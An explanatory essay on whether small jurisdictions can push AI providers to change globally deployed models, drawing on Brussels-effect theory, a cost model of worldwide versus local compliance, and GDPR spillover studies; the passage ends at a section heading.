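# Can small jurisdictions force safety changes on globally deployed AI models?

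## What a regulator can demand and how an AI provider can respond

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer the same few AI models in well over a hundred countries, but the rules for those models come mostly from national and state governments. When a government objects to something a chatbot does, the company that offers it (the provider) may fix the problem for everyone, fix it only for users in that jurisdiction, or stop serving them. A small jurisdiction can sometimes bring about a fix for everyone, but seldom by itself, because the provider can usually offer a local version or leave the market. A worldwide change becomes likely only when the demand affects parts of the product that are expensive to vary by country, or when regulators in a larger market or several other jurisdictions want the same thing.

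### Small markets, alone and inside blocs

Here, a jurisdiction of any geographic size is "small" if the provider could give up its market without serious loss. The best single measure is its share of the provider's revenue, and by that measure nearly every country is small. In one breakdown of the use of its Claude models, Anthropic attributed 21.6% of the world total to the United States. In a sample of about 975,000 conversations from November 2025, India ranked second with only 5.8%.

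Revenue is more concentrated than use. Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese wire item on the company's stock-market filing, reported that about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. If foreign revenue followed foreign use, India would supply about 2.5% of sales, and most countries would supply far less. This estimate gives only the order of magnitude, because the usage figures cover the consumer service and subscriptions brought in less than a fifth of revenue. A provider deciding whether to leave a market may also consider the market's growth and the risk of looking unreliable to governments elsewhere that are thinking of buying.

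Italy is also a small market, but its data-protection authority enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. If the authority finds that a chatbot violates the GDPR, the provider has the same problem in Germany and France, and leaving Italy doesn't solve it. Illinois passes its own laws, which no other state has to follow. It has leverage because it is part of the United States, which an American provider can't leave, and excluding one state from a national service means turning away people who commute across the state line or whose employer has offices on both sides of it. Congress can override state law, so that leverage is not entirely secure. Malaysia's orders bind nobody abroad, and a provider that leaves loses little beyond its Malaysian customers. A success for Italy is therefore weak evidence about what Malaysia could achieve.

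### The layers of an AI product

How easily a provider can make a version for one country depends on where in the product the change has to happen.

The bottom layer is the training data, the text, images and code from which a model learns. Training turns it into weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Users everywhere normally share the same training data and weights. A provider that wanted a separate Malaysian model built without certain data would have to assemble a second dataset, pay for a second training run, and then test and maintain two models. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call this "early forking". The earlier the two versions diverge, the more work the company duplicates and the more it loses of the economies of scale that make a large model worth training. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a finished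 model, also changes the weights but costs far less than starting again. Each variant still needs its own tests.

Safety filters are programs, separate from the model's weights, that check the user's request or the model's answer and block some of them. System instructions are text that the provider puts before every conversation to steer the model's behaviour. A provider can keep several versions of the filters and instructions and choose between them when a request arrives. The interface (which features appear, with what warnings and labels) and the account rules (minimum age, age checks, terms of use, what happens to stored chats) are even easier to vary, and software companies have varied them by country for decades. Siegmann and Anderljung give Tesla as an example of a late fork. It cut back Autopilot functions in the EU with a software update, to comply with a 2018 revision of the rules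 there, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

It is useful to distinguish model-level changes, which alter the training data, the training or the weights, from service-level changes, which alter anything built on top of the model. A model-level change affects every service that runs on the changed model, but a provider can limit a service-level change to one jurisdiction.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes one global model that the company adapts to particular countries, starting with a pilot for students in Estonia that draws on the local curriculum. OpenAI says a local version may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts. Where a law obliges the company to leave something out, it promises that each answer will tell the user what type of information is missing and why. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model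 Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, also barred localization from overriding the firmer rules, "except as it relates to legal compliance". OpenAI therefore already has a way to make the changes a government wants for its own citizens. This makes it harder for a government to get a change for everybody, because changing only the local version is cheaper for the company.

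A provider may still apply a change worldwide even when it could cheaply limit the change to one country. A warning label, for example, costs almost nothing to show in one country or in all of them. Google, Facebook and other large platforms applied the EU's code of conduct on hate speech worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung cite this as a case where a few dominant firms moved together, so that none put itself at a disadvantage.

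Most of this does not apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Once the parameters are released, the developer cannot control the upper layers on other people's machines, and whoever runs the model can leave the filters off.

### How geofencing works

To serve different versions in different countries, a provider has to know where its users are. Geofencing, in which a provider restricts its own feature or service by location, relies on several clues, none of them very good alone. Every internet connection comes from a numerical IP address, and databases match blocks of these addresses to countries. The check is quick and almost free, but it shows where the connection is, which may not be where the person is. The billing country of a payment card, the country code of a phone number and the country of an app-store account are better evidence of where somebody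 lives.

OpenAI uses more than one of them. According to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, OpenAI may block or suspend an account used from an unsupported country, and paying with a method from such a country also leads to a block. OpenAI's help centre also has articles on phone verification, whether internet-based numbers qualify, and "unsupported country" errors at sign-up. The checks may wrongly lock out customers who travel, and some customers keep seeing the error after they return home, until they clear their browser's cookies.

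A virtual private network (VPN) weakens all this by sending the user's traffic through a server in another country, so the provider sees the server's address instead of the user's. Providers can counter this, and OpenAI warns that using a VPN may trigger a block because it masks the original address. A VPN also doesn't change the user's bank card or phone number, so a paid account is harder to disguise than a free one.

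How much the leaks matter depends on the rule. Siegmann and Anderljung, writing before the EU had settled its AI law, expected the law to require little more than a good-faith effort, such as checking IP addresses or offering the compliant version through EU app stores. That is enough for a privacy notice. It is much less adequate for keeping a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it, because those with the strongest motive are the most likely to use a VPN. A filter that works in only one country also does little to protect its citizens from someone abroad who uses the unfiltered version against them. In these cases, a small jurisdiction's regulator has a decent argument for requesting a worldwide change, whether or not it has the power to get one.

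### The regulator's levers

The tools differ mainly in how much they hurt a provider that would be content to leave.

- A fine. The GDPR's ceiling for serious breaches is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a fine can far exceed what the company earns in the country. Collecting it is harder if the company has no assets there.
- A processing ban, which forbids the company to handle personal data from people in the territory. A chatbot can hardly answer without processing what its users type, so in practice this can mean switching it off.
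- Blocking, in which the state has network operators cut off access. It needs no cooperation from the provider, and a VPN gets round it.
- Removal from the national app stores, which works through Apple and Google. The website stays up unless the state blocks that too.
- Binding commitments, undertakings that the company gives in order to close a case and that the regulator can enforce with fines. Because the two sides negotiate the text, it can go into the details of a product, and a company may agree to terms that the regulator could not have imposed.
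- Publicity. A published finding costs little, and regulators, journalists and litigants in other countries can all make use of it.

Some orders can apply to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, holds in an opinion on AI models that authorities may act against a developer that trained a model on personal data unlawfully (EDPB, 2024). An authority may fine the developer, temporarily limit the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. Where partial erasure is impossible, the authority may order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model. The order must be proportionate, and the authority may consider the severity of the breach, the amount of data involved, whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining would be enough. Italy's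 privacy code also bars anyone from using data processed in breach of the law.

A provider that actually erased a model could not run it in other countries either. A finding that a model came from an infringement can also have effects abroad through the provider's business customers, because the EDPB expects a company that deploys someone else's model to check whether a court or authority has made such a finding. But the same EDPB opinion also contains milder remedies. It lists output filters, which keep a model from reproducing personal data, among the measures that can count in a provider's favour, and a provider can run a filter in one country but not another.

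### The provider's responses

Six responses cover nearly everything that providers do:

- Worldwide change: the provider alters the product for all users.
- Regional change: it alters the product across a bloc such as the EU.
- National change: it alters the product only in the country or state that acted.
- Withholding: it does not launch the product or feature there.
- Withdrawal: it ends a service that people there already had.
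- Defiance: it carries on as before, whatever the order requires.

Regional and national changes are both forms of differentiation, which means offering different versions in different places. A provider may give several of these responses in a single dispute. It may withdraw for a month, return with a national change, and extend that change to everyone a year later, so conclusions about a case can depend on when one examines it.

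### Who may act under European privacy law

All EU member states enforce the GDPR, but their powers in a given case differ. When a company handles data across borders, the authority in the country of its main European establishment takes the lead, which for many American technology companies means Ireland. The lead authority investigates, consults the others and circulates a draft decision, and the EDPB settles any dispute they cannot resolve. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the other authorities can still act alone in some circumstances. They may take a local case that the lead authority declines, and they may act on matters to which the GDPR does not apply. In urgent cases, they may impose provisional measures on their own territory for up to three months. Hamburg's commissioner did this in 2021 against Facebook's use of WhatsApp data, although Ireland had the lead, as described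 on JD Supra. To make such measures final, authorities must go to the EDPB. The law presumes urgency if the lead authority fails to supply information that another authority has formally requested. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025) provides for the same presumption when another authority has warned of a need to act and the lead authority extends its deadline for a draft decision and then misses it. A provider with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so any national authority can proceed against it. Italy's power over a chatbot therefore depends a good deal on whether the provider has its main European establishment in another member state, such as Ireland.

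### When a worldwide change counts as the regulator's doing

If a regulator issues an order in March and a chatbot behaves differently everywhere by June, the order may have caused the change, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

Judging a regulator's influence on an AI product requires knowing what changed, for whom, and when. A reworded privacy policy, a new filter and a retrained model differ greatly in scale, but a company's announcement can easily blur the differences. Announcements are also often vague about which countries a change covers, which can be checked by examining the product from a country not involved in the dispute. Work that began before an inquiry did not result from it, but a change made before the regulator's demands became public may have, because companies usually learn of those demands well before the public does. A company may also change a product to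 head off an order that then never comes. Influence of this kind leaves almost no trace, so a count of orders and responses will miss some of it.

The best evidence that a provider changed its model's behaviour is a comparison by someone other than the provider, using the same requests from several countries before and after the change. Without that, we know only that the company announced a change. Even a measured difference may have nothing to do with the regulator, because providers replace their models every few months and behaviour shifts with each release.

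The hardest part of judging whether a small country's order changed a provider's behavior is ruling out other pressure. By the time the country acts, the provider may also face lawsuits, bad press, nervous advertisers and inquiries in much larger markets, and it might have made the change without the order. The evidence that the order mattered is strong when the change follows its terms point by point and the other pressure was absent or came later. A statement from the provider that it acted because of the order also helps, but only somewhat, because companies have reasons to misreport their motives. A company may want to flatter a regulator it must keep dealing with, or to deny that an order moved it so that other governments don't issue similar ones.

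## When theory expects a company to apply one country's rule everywhere

### From California's car rules to the Brussels Effect

The idea that one state's rule can change products elsewhere grew out of research on cars. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described the California effect. California had a large car market and strict limits on exhaust emissions. Carmakers had to meet these limits to sell there, and because building one kind of car is cheaper than building two, they had a reason to build all their cars that way. This is the opposite of the race to the bottom that critics of globalization had warned of, in which governments relax their standards to stop businesses from moving abroad.

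Later tests support the idea for cars more than for environmental policy in general. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2012) studied developing countries that export cars and car parts to countries with stricter emission standards, and found a pattern consistent with trade raising standards. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined what industries in American states spent on reducing pollution of all kinds between 1977 and 1994, and found "at best a minor role for California". The difference may be that exhaust limits apply to a product that crosses borders, while much of the spending on pollution goes into factories and power stations, which stay where they are.

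The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, extended the idea to the European Union, and expanded the article into a book in 2020. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, a shorter version of the article, gives five conditions under which a single jurisdiction can set rules for the world:

- It has a large domestic market, so that companies can't afford to leave.
- It has regulatory capacity, meaning institutions able to write rules and enforce them.
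- It is willing to adopt strict rules. A company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the laxer ones as well.
- It regulates inelastic targets, which can't easily move away. Consumers stay where they live when a rule tightens, but capital can go to another country.
- The company's conduct or production is non-divisible. For legal, technical or economic reasons, the company can't keep different standards in different markets.

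When these conditions hold, companies follow the EU's rule even in places that don't require it, which is called de facto diffusion. This may lead to de jure diffusion, in which other governments copy the rule into their own law. Bradford attributes this link to lobbying by exporters that have already paid to meet the EU standard and want their competitors at home to bear the same cost. Often, though, other governments never copy the rule. American food safety, privacy and antitrust law stayed different from Europe's even though many American companies worked to European standards.

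Other governments can do little to stop a company from applying the EU's rule everywhere. A country that prefers a laxer rule can't counter the EU by passing one, because a product that meets the EU's rule also meets the laxer one. If the country passed a rule stricter than the EU's, it would be left with an even stricter rule than the one it disliked.

A small jurisdiction fails the first condition, market size, but that doesn't necessarily stop its rule from spreading. Market size, capacity and inelasticity explain why a company obeys a rule instead of leaving. Non-divisibility explains why it then changes the product for everyone else, and that depends on how the company makes the product, not on how many customers the regulator can take away.

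### Staying in the market and selling one product

Siegmann and Anderljung use a decision tree to separate two choices a company faces when a jurisdiction adopts a stricter rule than other countries have. The company first decides whether to stay in that market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product in other countries too or keep a non-compliant version for them. The rule spreads de facto only if the company stays and sells the compliant product abroad.

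A company's decision whether to apply one country's rule everywhere depends on market properties, the stringency of the rule, regulatory capacity, inelasticity, and the cost of differentiation. These five factors refine Bradford's conditions.

A market's absolute size affects whether a company stays in it, and its size relative to the rest of the world affects whether the company applies the change elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, based on its shares of AI spending (about 20%), software sales (22%) and economic output (15%). Hardly any single country outside the United States and China comes near that. For a rule to spread, companies must also sell across borders. The EU's chemicals law changed practice worldwide because the market for chemicals is highly globalised, but its rules for metals did not spread, because metal companies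 mostly sell within their own region. The leading AI providers sell globally, as chemical companies do.

Regulatory capacity includes the skill to write rules that companies can meet cheaply. The draft EU AI Act required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is nearly impossible for any large dataset. That requirement raises the cost of compliance without making anyone much safer, which gives companies more reason to leave the market or to offer the compliant version only there. A small regulator can avoid this mistake even though it can't make its market bigger.

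Inelastic demand matters both inside and outside the regulated market. Customers in that market must keep buying even if the rule makes the product more expensive or worse. Foreign customers can switch to rivals' products that don't follow the rule, so a company is more willing to extend a change they like or don't notice.

The two scholars add most on the last factor, the cost of differentiation. By the time a company considers the rest of the world, it has already committed to the fixed cost of building a compliant version, so that cost no longer affects the choice. The company compares what it would lose by selling the compliant version abroad, through lower sales and higher running costs, with what it would spend on maintaining a second version. The second version is expensive if the two must diverge early, during data collection or training, but cheap if they differ only by a filter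 or a notice.

The running costs of applying a rule everywhere can outweigh the savings from having one product. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of content moderators. Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 of them, according to a 2021 report, and their number grows roughly with the number of users, so a moderation rule costs more with every country the company extends it to. A company that already runs separate versions for other reasons has paid part of the cost of differentiation, so it can limit the next national rule to one country more cheaply. Laws that make companies store data locally have this side effect, as do the country-specific settings that AI providers build for language and culture.

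### What they predicted for AI

The two scholars applied this to the 2021 draft of the AI Act and reached different predictions for different kinds of rule.

They thought worldwide change was likely in some cases for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many uses. This would depend on whether the Act covered such models, how large the market for "high-risk" uses such as hiring became, and whether compliance required early forking. Customers could add to the pressure. A company that uses a language model to summarise job applicants' answers might find it hard to comply if the underlying model did not, and might require compliance in its contract with the provider.

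The legislators later settled the point about coverage. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) describes the compromise text, which imposes disclosure duties on all general-purpose models and further duties, including risk evaluation, on those that create "systemic risk". The point about early forking is harder to settle. Siegmann and Anderljung treated it as an empirical question whether developers could correct a model's behaviour by fine-tuning or filtering it after training. The better these corrections work, the easier it is to comply in one country only, so progress in controlling models may make a worldwide change less likely.

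They expected little from prohibitions, because a company can obey a ban by not offering the product in the EU. They allowed two exceptions. A company that can remove the forbidden feature and keep the rest of the product might do so everywhere. A ban may also change what customers in other countries find acceptable. The first exception matters a good deal for chatbots, because a provider that is forbidden to give one kind of answer still has a product worth selling.

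Costs hardly matter for transparency notices, which tell people that they are talking to a machine. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the outcome would depend on whether customers came to see a notice as a sign of honesty. Alex Engler, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), was more confident that most websites would show the notice to everyone, because no company would build a separate chatbot for Europeans over something so trivial. He made an exception for phone apps, which companies often already publish in national versions.

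The disagreement is small, but it shows a weakness in the theory. When all the costs are low, habit or a product manager's preference may decide what the company does, and no theory of markets predicts those very well.

### The choice as a comparison of costs

A simple model makes the argument easier to apply to a particular order. Five quantities matter, all measured over the same period of, say, five years:

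- *M* is the profit that the provider expects from the regulated market.
- *c* is the cost of complying there.
- *F* is the cost of keeping two versions, including a second round of testing and the work of telling users in different countries apart.
- *e* is the net extra cost of complying everywhere else. It consists of lost sales and higher running costs abroad, minus any gains there.
- *P* is the expected penalty for ignoring the order: the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to bear it.

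The provider chooses the cheapest of four options: leaving the market, which costs *M*; offering two versions, which costs *c* + *F*; offering one version worldwide, which costs *c* + *e*; or defying the rule, which costs *P*.

The numbers below are illustrative. The market is worth 20 in profit (*M* = 20), and local compliance costs 2 (*c* = 2). For now, the penalty is high enough that the company won't defy the rule.

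| Cost of two versions (*F*) | Extra cost elsewhere (*e*) | Leave | Two versions | One worldwide version | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 20 | 7 | 5 | Worldwide change |
| 5 | 12 | 20 | 7 | 14 | Two versions |
| 30 | 40 | 20 | 32 | 42 | Departure |

The top row might be a fix to a shared component that users elsewhere hardly notice. In the middle row, *e* is high because the rule annoys customers, for example by requiring a filter that refuses popular requests. The bottom row is what one would expect if a regulator demanded a model trained without a large and useful part of its data. A second model would be expensive, but giving everyone a weaker model would cost the company even more.

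A worldwide version is better for the provider than two versions when *e* is smaller than *F*. The provider pays the local cost *c* either way, so it doesn't affect this comparison, and the size of the regulator's market, *M*, doesn't directly affect it either. A worldwide version is better than leaving only when *c* + *e* is smaller than *M*, so market size does matter for that choice.

A small market (a low *M*) limits how costly a demand can be before the provider leaves, but it does not rule out worldwide change when *e* is low. If the market in the top row were worth only 4, the provider would leave, since a worldwide change costs 5. If *c* were also only 0.5 and *e* only 0.3, a worldwide change would cost 0.8 and the provider would make it. A larger market does not guarantee worldwide change either. If the market in the bottom row were worth 200 instead of 20, the provider would stay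 but make two versions at a cost of 32, so only that market's residents would get the change.

Market size matters indirectly, through *e*, and this works against small jurisdictions. Suppose that compliance costs the same amount for each user, as human review of flagged conversations roughly does, and that the regulated market has a share *s* of the world's users. Then *e* = *c*(1 − *s*)/*s*. Extending the rule to everyone else costs four times as much as complying locally if the market has 20% of users, and 99 times as much if it has 1%. If compliance is instead a one-off expense, such as rewriting a piece of code, *e* may be close to zero whatever the size of the market. A small country's demands are therefore most likely to spread when the provider has to pay for them only once.

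If enforcement is weak, a provider may ignore the order altogether. Suppose *P* is 4 in the top row, for example because the fine is 40 and the provider has a one-in-ten chance of ever paying it. Ignoring the order then costs 4 and obeying it worldwide costs 5, so the provider ignores it. A regulator can raise *P* by finding assets to seize or by blocking the service. But blocking can take away at most the profit from the local market, so it is a weak threat where *M* is small.

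Other regulators can change the result in the opposite direction. In the middle row, the extra cost elsewhere is 12, and the provider makes two versions. If regulators in other countries make 8 of that 12 compulsory, the provider pays the 8 however it responds to the original order. Only the remaining 4 is voluntary, so one worldwide version costs 2 + 4 = 6, compared with 7 for two versions, and the provider makes the change worldwide.

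The original regulator's market is no larger than before, and its order hasn't changed. So a small country may get a worldwide change by asking for something that larger markets already require in part. That country deserves part of the credit, because without its order the provider might have left the last 4 undone.

### What the comparison leaves out

Providers don't have these numbers, and some of what worries them is difficult to price.

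Reputation can raise or lower *e*. Siegmann and Anderljung note that customers and journalists dislike double standards, as Nestlé found when critics accused it of lower standards in some developing countries. They add that employees of technology companies have a record of protesting against their employers. A provider that protects children from a harmful answer in one country needs a good explanation for not doing so in another. Zach Meyers, in the Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025), writes that the pressure reverses when the legally required version is worse for users. Meta offered paid subscriptions in place of targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram only in Europe, and Microsoft confined its versions of Windows without its own media player or browser to the EU. On this view, a safety rule that users see as protection will spread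 to more countries than one they see as a nuisance, even if both cost the same to implement.

Fear of precedent is harder to observe. A provider that gives way to one small country has less of an excuse to refuse the next one, so it may fight an order, or leave the country, even when complying with that order alone would be easy. The same fear can instead lead a provider to make a modest change everywhere and describe it as voluntary, because doing so may avoid a series of formal orders with different wording.

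A small jurisdiction can spread its rule without relying on its market if other regulators copy it. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish four channels of this de jure diffusion. Governments may adopt a foreign rule because it looks like a good blueprint, or they may agree on it in international bodies. Companies that already comply may lobby for it, or a powerful jurisdiction may make it a condition of trade.

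A small country can't do much with trade conditions, but it can write a usable blueprint early, and the two scholars count being early as an advantage in itself. Lobbying by companies is common in the history of American and Californian rules, but the scholars found it documented for only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme. For a small jurisdiction, the usual order may even reverse, with other governments copying the rule first and the provider changing its product everywhere once enough of them have.

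The provider's home government may also intervene. Meyers expected the second Trump administration to be more willing to retaliate against European rules it considered unfair to American technology companies. Tariffs could cost a small country that relies on trade with the United States far more than the chatbot is worth, so the threat of them may lead its regulator to withdraw a demand that the provider would have accepted.

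The model also treats compliance as all or nothing. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes a longer game in which companies can evade a rule by moving the regulated activity abroad while still serving the same customers. Google, for example, scanned books in the United States, where it had a fair-use defence under copyright law, and showed the results to European readers. A government can respond by extending its law to conduct abroad, as American and European competition authorities did with foreign cartels. Lancieri and colleagues associate this response especially with large countries.

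An AI developer could avoid rules on training in the same way, because it can train a model in one country and offer it in another. A small regulator can partly address this by regulating how the model behaves for users in its territory, but a developer can more easily satisfy that kind of rule with a local filter.

### The sceptics

Engler expected the AI Act to affect some products abroad but not to set a general world standard. He reasoned that a manufacturer saves money by keeping one production line, whereas code is flexible enough for a developer to run one process for Europe and a looser one elsewhere. A company that builds hiring software already makes many separate models for different employers and languages. It might keep performance logs for all of them, since logging is easy once the code is written, but it would probably reserve costly human oversight for the models the law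 covers. LinkedIn's recommendations, by contrast, draw on one worldwide network of users, so a change for Europeans is difficult to isolate.

This is a good argument against expecting whole laws to spread, and it fits the comparison of costs quite well, since logging has a low *e* and human oversight has a high one. AI chatbots fall between Engler's two examples. Users everywhere share the same weights, as LinkedIn's users share its network, but the filters and notices are as flexible as any other code. His scepticism therefore applies most to demands that the provider can meet by changing the filters and notices. It applies less to demands that require changing the weights, although the provider may prefer to leave the market rather than meet those.

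Almada and Radu think the AI Act is likely to have a Brussels Effect, but they object to what would spread. The Act follows the pattern of EU product-safety law, which calculates risk as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. That works tolerably for a physical hazard, such as a toaster that might explode, but badly for a violation of fundamental rights that nobody can quantify, or for many small harms that add up. Much of the detail also comes from private standard-setting bodies, where the public has little say. Countries that copied the Act would copy these gaps, and the EU would find it harder to repair them later by treaty.

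A rule with a gap can still do good, and governments may add protections of their own. But if demands that cost companies little spread most easily, a small jurisdiction that wants worldwide influence has a reason to ask for little. A notice that everyone sees may protect people less than a thorough safeguard in one country, so the number of countries in which a provider makes a change is a poor measure of how much the change matters.

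Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, questions whether one jurisdiction sets the rules for the rest. He prefers the theory of experimentalist governance, in which regulators who share a problem but don't know what works try different measures and borrow from one another. He argues that AI fits this theory because its risks are more uncertain than the privacy and hate-speech problems behind earlier cases of the Brussels Effect. AI companies may also want regulation to make their products trustworthy, and a few large companies may not come to dominate the market. The EU AI Act contains many procedures and open-ended duties, which leave room for later learning.

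Crum assessed the Act before most of it had taken effect, so his conclusion is a forecast. It also concerns relations between regulators more than the decisions of companies. A provider facing an order next month can't wait for regulators to learn from each other. Still, experimentalism is in one way more encouraging for small jurisdictions than Bradford's theory. A country with few customers can run a useful experiment, and a larger regulator that copies the result supplies the market power. This is slow, and the small country can't control whether anybody copies it.

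By 2025 the debate had moved on to whether the Brussels Effect was fading altogether. Crum noted that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris AI summit's statement that February, and that the European Commission was considering a pause in implementing the AI Act. Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, gave two deeper reasons for doubt. The United States and China were competing through subsidies and export controls, where the EU finds it hard to act as one. And many governments had begun to want their own AI models, built on their own languages and data. Lancieri and colleagues also predicted fragmentation, with occasional cooperation. They expected neither the EU nor the United States to impose its AI rules on the world, because other countries had too much at stake.

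Meyers was less pessimistic. Europe took about 30% of the world's imports of services, and its share was still rising in 2023. Meta earned 22% of its revenue there and Apple 24%. He also argued that digital companies have more to lose from leaving than exporters of goods do. A manufacturer can ship its unsold goods to another country, but an online service can usually reach customers in other countries already, so it can't replace the lost revenue there. But he worried about the quality of European law and the growing number of products that companies delayed or withheld.

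His point about lost revenue should help small markets as well, since even a modest profit is worth keeping if serving one more country costs next to nothing. It applies less neatly to AI, because every answer from a large model uses expensive computing capacity. A provider that is short of capacity can leave a market and sell the capacity it frees to customers elsewhere, which lowers the true value of *M* and so the cost of leaving.

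If Mok and Lancieri's group are right about fragmentation, the effects on small jurisdictions would be mixed. A country with a decent model of its own loses less when a foreign provider leaves, so its regulator can credibly threaten to block the service. But conflicting national rules also force providers to build systems for producing national versions. Once a provider has those systems, each new version costs little, so *F* falls for every later demand. Providers then apply a rule only in the country that made it, when they would once have applied it everywhere to avoid making a second version.

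## What websites and apps changed outside the regulated territory

The best large-scale evidence on these predictions comes from privacy law. The GDPR took effect on one day, 25 May 2018, and anyone can read a website's privacy policy or record which trackers it loads. Researchers could therefore compare how companies treated Europeans and everyone else.

### What companies promised

That spring Google and Facebook announced new privacy terms for users everywhere, which many commentators took as an example of the Brussels Effect. In *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), the legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter checked whether other companies had done the same. The dataset tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites, mostly week by week, from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were among the most visited sites in the United States and belonged to companies outside the EU. The other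 336 served users in Germany or Britain and showed what companies did when they had to comply.

Between April and July 2018, around when the GDPR took effect, half of the American privacy policies gained at least 10% new text, compared with 6% over three months the previous winter. But much of the new text applied only to Europeans. Pinterest showed everyone the same policy, which gave only users in the European Economic Area the rights to see, correct and delete their data. Amazon rewrote the policy on its European sites and left the American one unchanged.

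To count rights instead of words, Frankenreiter used a random sample of 150 American sites whose policies readers had scored by hand against nine GDPR requirements. By October 2018, the average site met 3.0 of the nine for Europeans and 1.2 for Americans. Fifty-two sites met more than half of the requirements for Europeans, but only ten of those, about one in five, did so for Americans. Fifty-eight of the 150 gave Europeans better terms. Most of the other 92 promised little to anyone, so equal treatment alone doesn't show that a site applied the GDPR's terms worldwide. In a summary for ProMarket, Frankenreiter called Google's and Facebook's decisions "outliers, not the norm".

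*Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024), which seems to contradict this, found that 75% of the 177 firms it examined used the same policy for American and European users. That is much weaker evidence that Americans received European rights than that firms rarely write two documents. A single policy can give Americans and Europeans different rights, as Pinterest's does, and a firm counts as uniform even if its policy falls short of the GDPR. Davis said in an interview for NYU Law's *Catching Spills* that many American policies still didn't comply, and that compliance was imperfect in Europe too.

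The two studies also differ on why some firms extended the terms. Frankenreiter argued that if the reason were the cost of running two systems, uniform terms should be most common among sites with many European visitors and among smaller sites, which have less to gain from a second system. But among the 70 sites that had strengthened their policies, the European share of visitors made no significant difference, and larger sites were more likely to offer uniform terms, as were dating and adult sites. Frankenreiter suggested that firms were trying to attract customers who care about privacy, or that the largest firms hoped to persuade American regulators that no new law was necessary.

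Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found support for the cost explanation, since terms that were cheap to honour spread more than expensive ones. Their strongest predictor, though, was whether the firm had an office in the EU. They suggest that in-house lawyers and other staff there persuade their American colleagues to take the rule seriously. If they are right, a small country where a provider employs people may have more influence than the provider's sales there would suggest.

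Seventy sites is a small sample, and privacy terms are a weak test of the theory that companies make one version when two would be expensive. Limiting a paragraph to Europeans costs almost nothing, so the theory predicts separate terms. Frankenreiter's results count more against the common belief that privacy rules are expensive to vary by country.

A company may also break the promises in its privacy policy. Facebook said in April 2018 that it would use face recognition only for people who turned it on. Europeans did have to turn it on, but the US government later alleged in a complaint that it was already on for many Americans. Companies can also withdraw worldwide promises. Airbnb's April 2018 policy let any user ask the company to erase their data, but from January 2019 the company offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

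### What their pages did

A typical web page calls on servers run by other companies for advertisements, visitor statistics, videos and other services, and each of these servers can collect data about the visitor. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) counted the outside domains that 110,706 websites called on, about twice a month from May 2017 to November 2018. It sorted the sites by where the owner was and whether they had a European audience, then estimated how the count changed when the GDPR took effect, allowing for each site's usual level and the existing upward trend.

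| Site's owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains | Change in outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The bottom row shows the spillover, which is small. These sites made requests to about 15 outside domains each, so a drop of 2.2% is about a third of one domain. The drop also didn't last, and by November 2018 the number of outside domains on these sites was well above its old level. The number of those domains that set cookies had returned to its old level by October, but then fell again, perhaps because Apple and Mozilla had added tracking protection to their browsers.

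Some of the drop may not be spillover. The team identified sites with a European audience by address, language or traffic rankings, but had rankings for fewer than half of the sites. An English-language .com site with some European customers could therefore be counted in the bottom row even though the GDPR applied to it. The team also lacked a proper control group, because the GDPR could in principle reach any website. However, piracy sites, which have little reason to obey privacy law, showed no significant change, which makes a coincidence less likely. The main data came from servers in California, so the table shows what an American visitor received. A second dataset, with users in both Europe and the United States, showed a change in the same direction.

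The change came mostly from less popular sites, with little or none among the thousand most visited. Frankenreiter found that larger sites were more likely to extend their terms, but every site in that sample was large, so both results can be true. The big AI providers are far more like the top thousand sites than the rest.

### Why promises and code give different answers

Deletion requests come from one person at a time, so a company can ask where each person lives before answering and save a little money on every request it may refuse. An outside tracker, by contrast, sits in the page's shared code. Deleting that code removes the tracker for everyone, and keeping it only for Americans means checking every visitor's location. Under the GDPR, a website can also share liability for what its technology suppliers do with personal data. Peukert and colleagues note that a site that can't judge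 a supplier's risks is safest dropping the supplier.

However, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can act against a company that breaks its own privacy policy. This gives companies a reason not to promise Americans extra protections, even if their systems already provide them. Frankenreiter acknowledges that studying only policies will miss such improvements. Studying only trackers is also incomplete, because it doesn't show what a company does with the data on its own servers.

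An AI product has the same split between its data rights and terms of use, which are like the clauses in Pinterest's policy, and its weights, which are like a page's shared code.

### The same site seen from several countries

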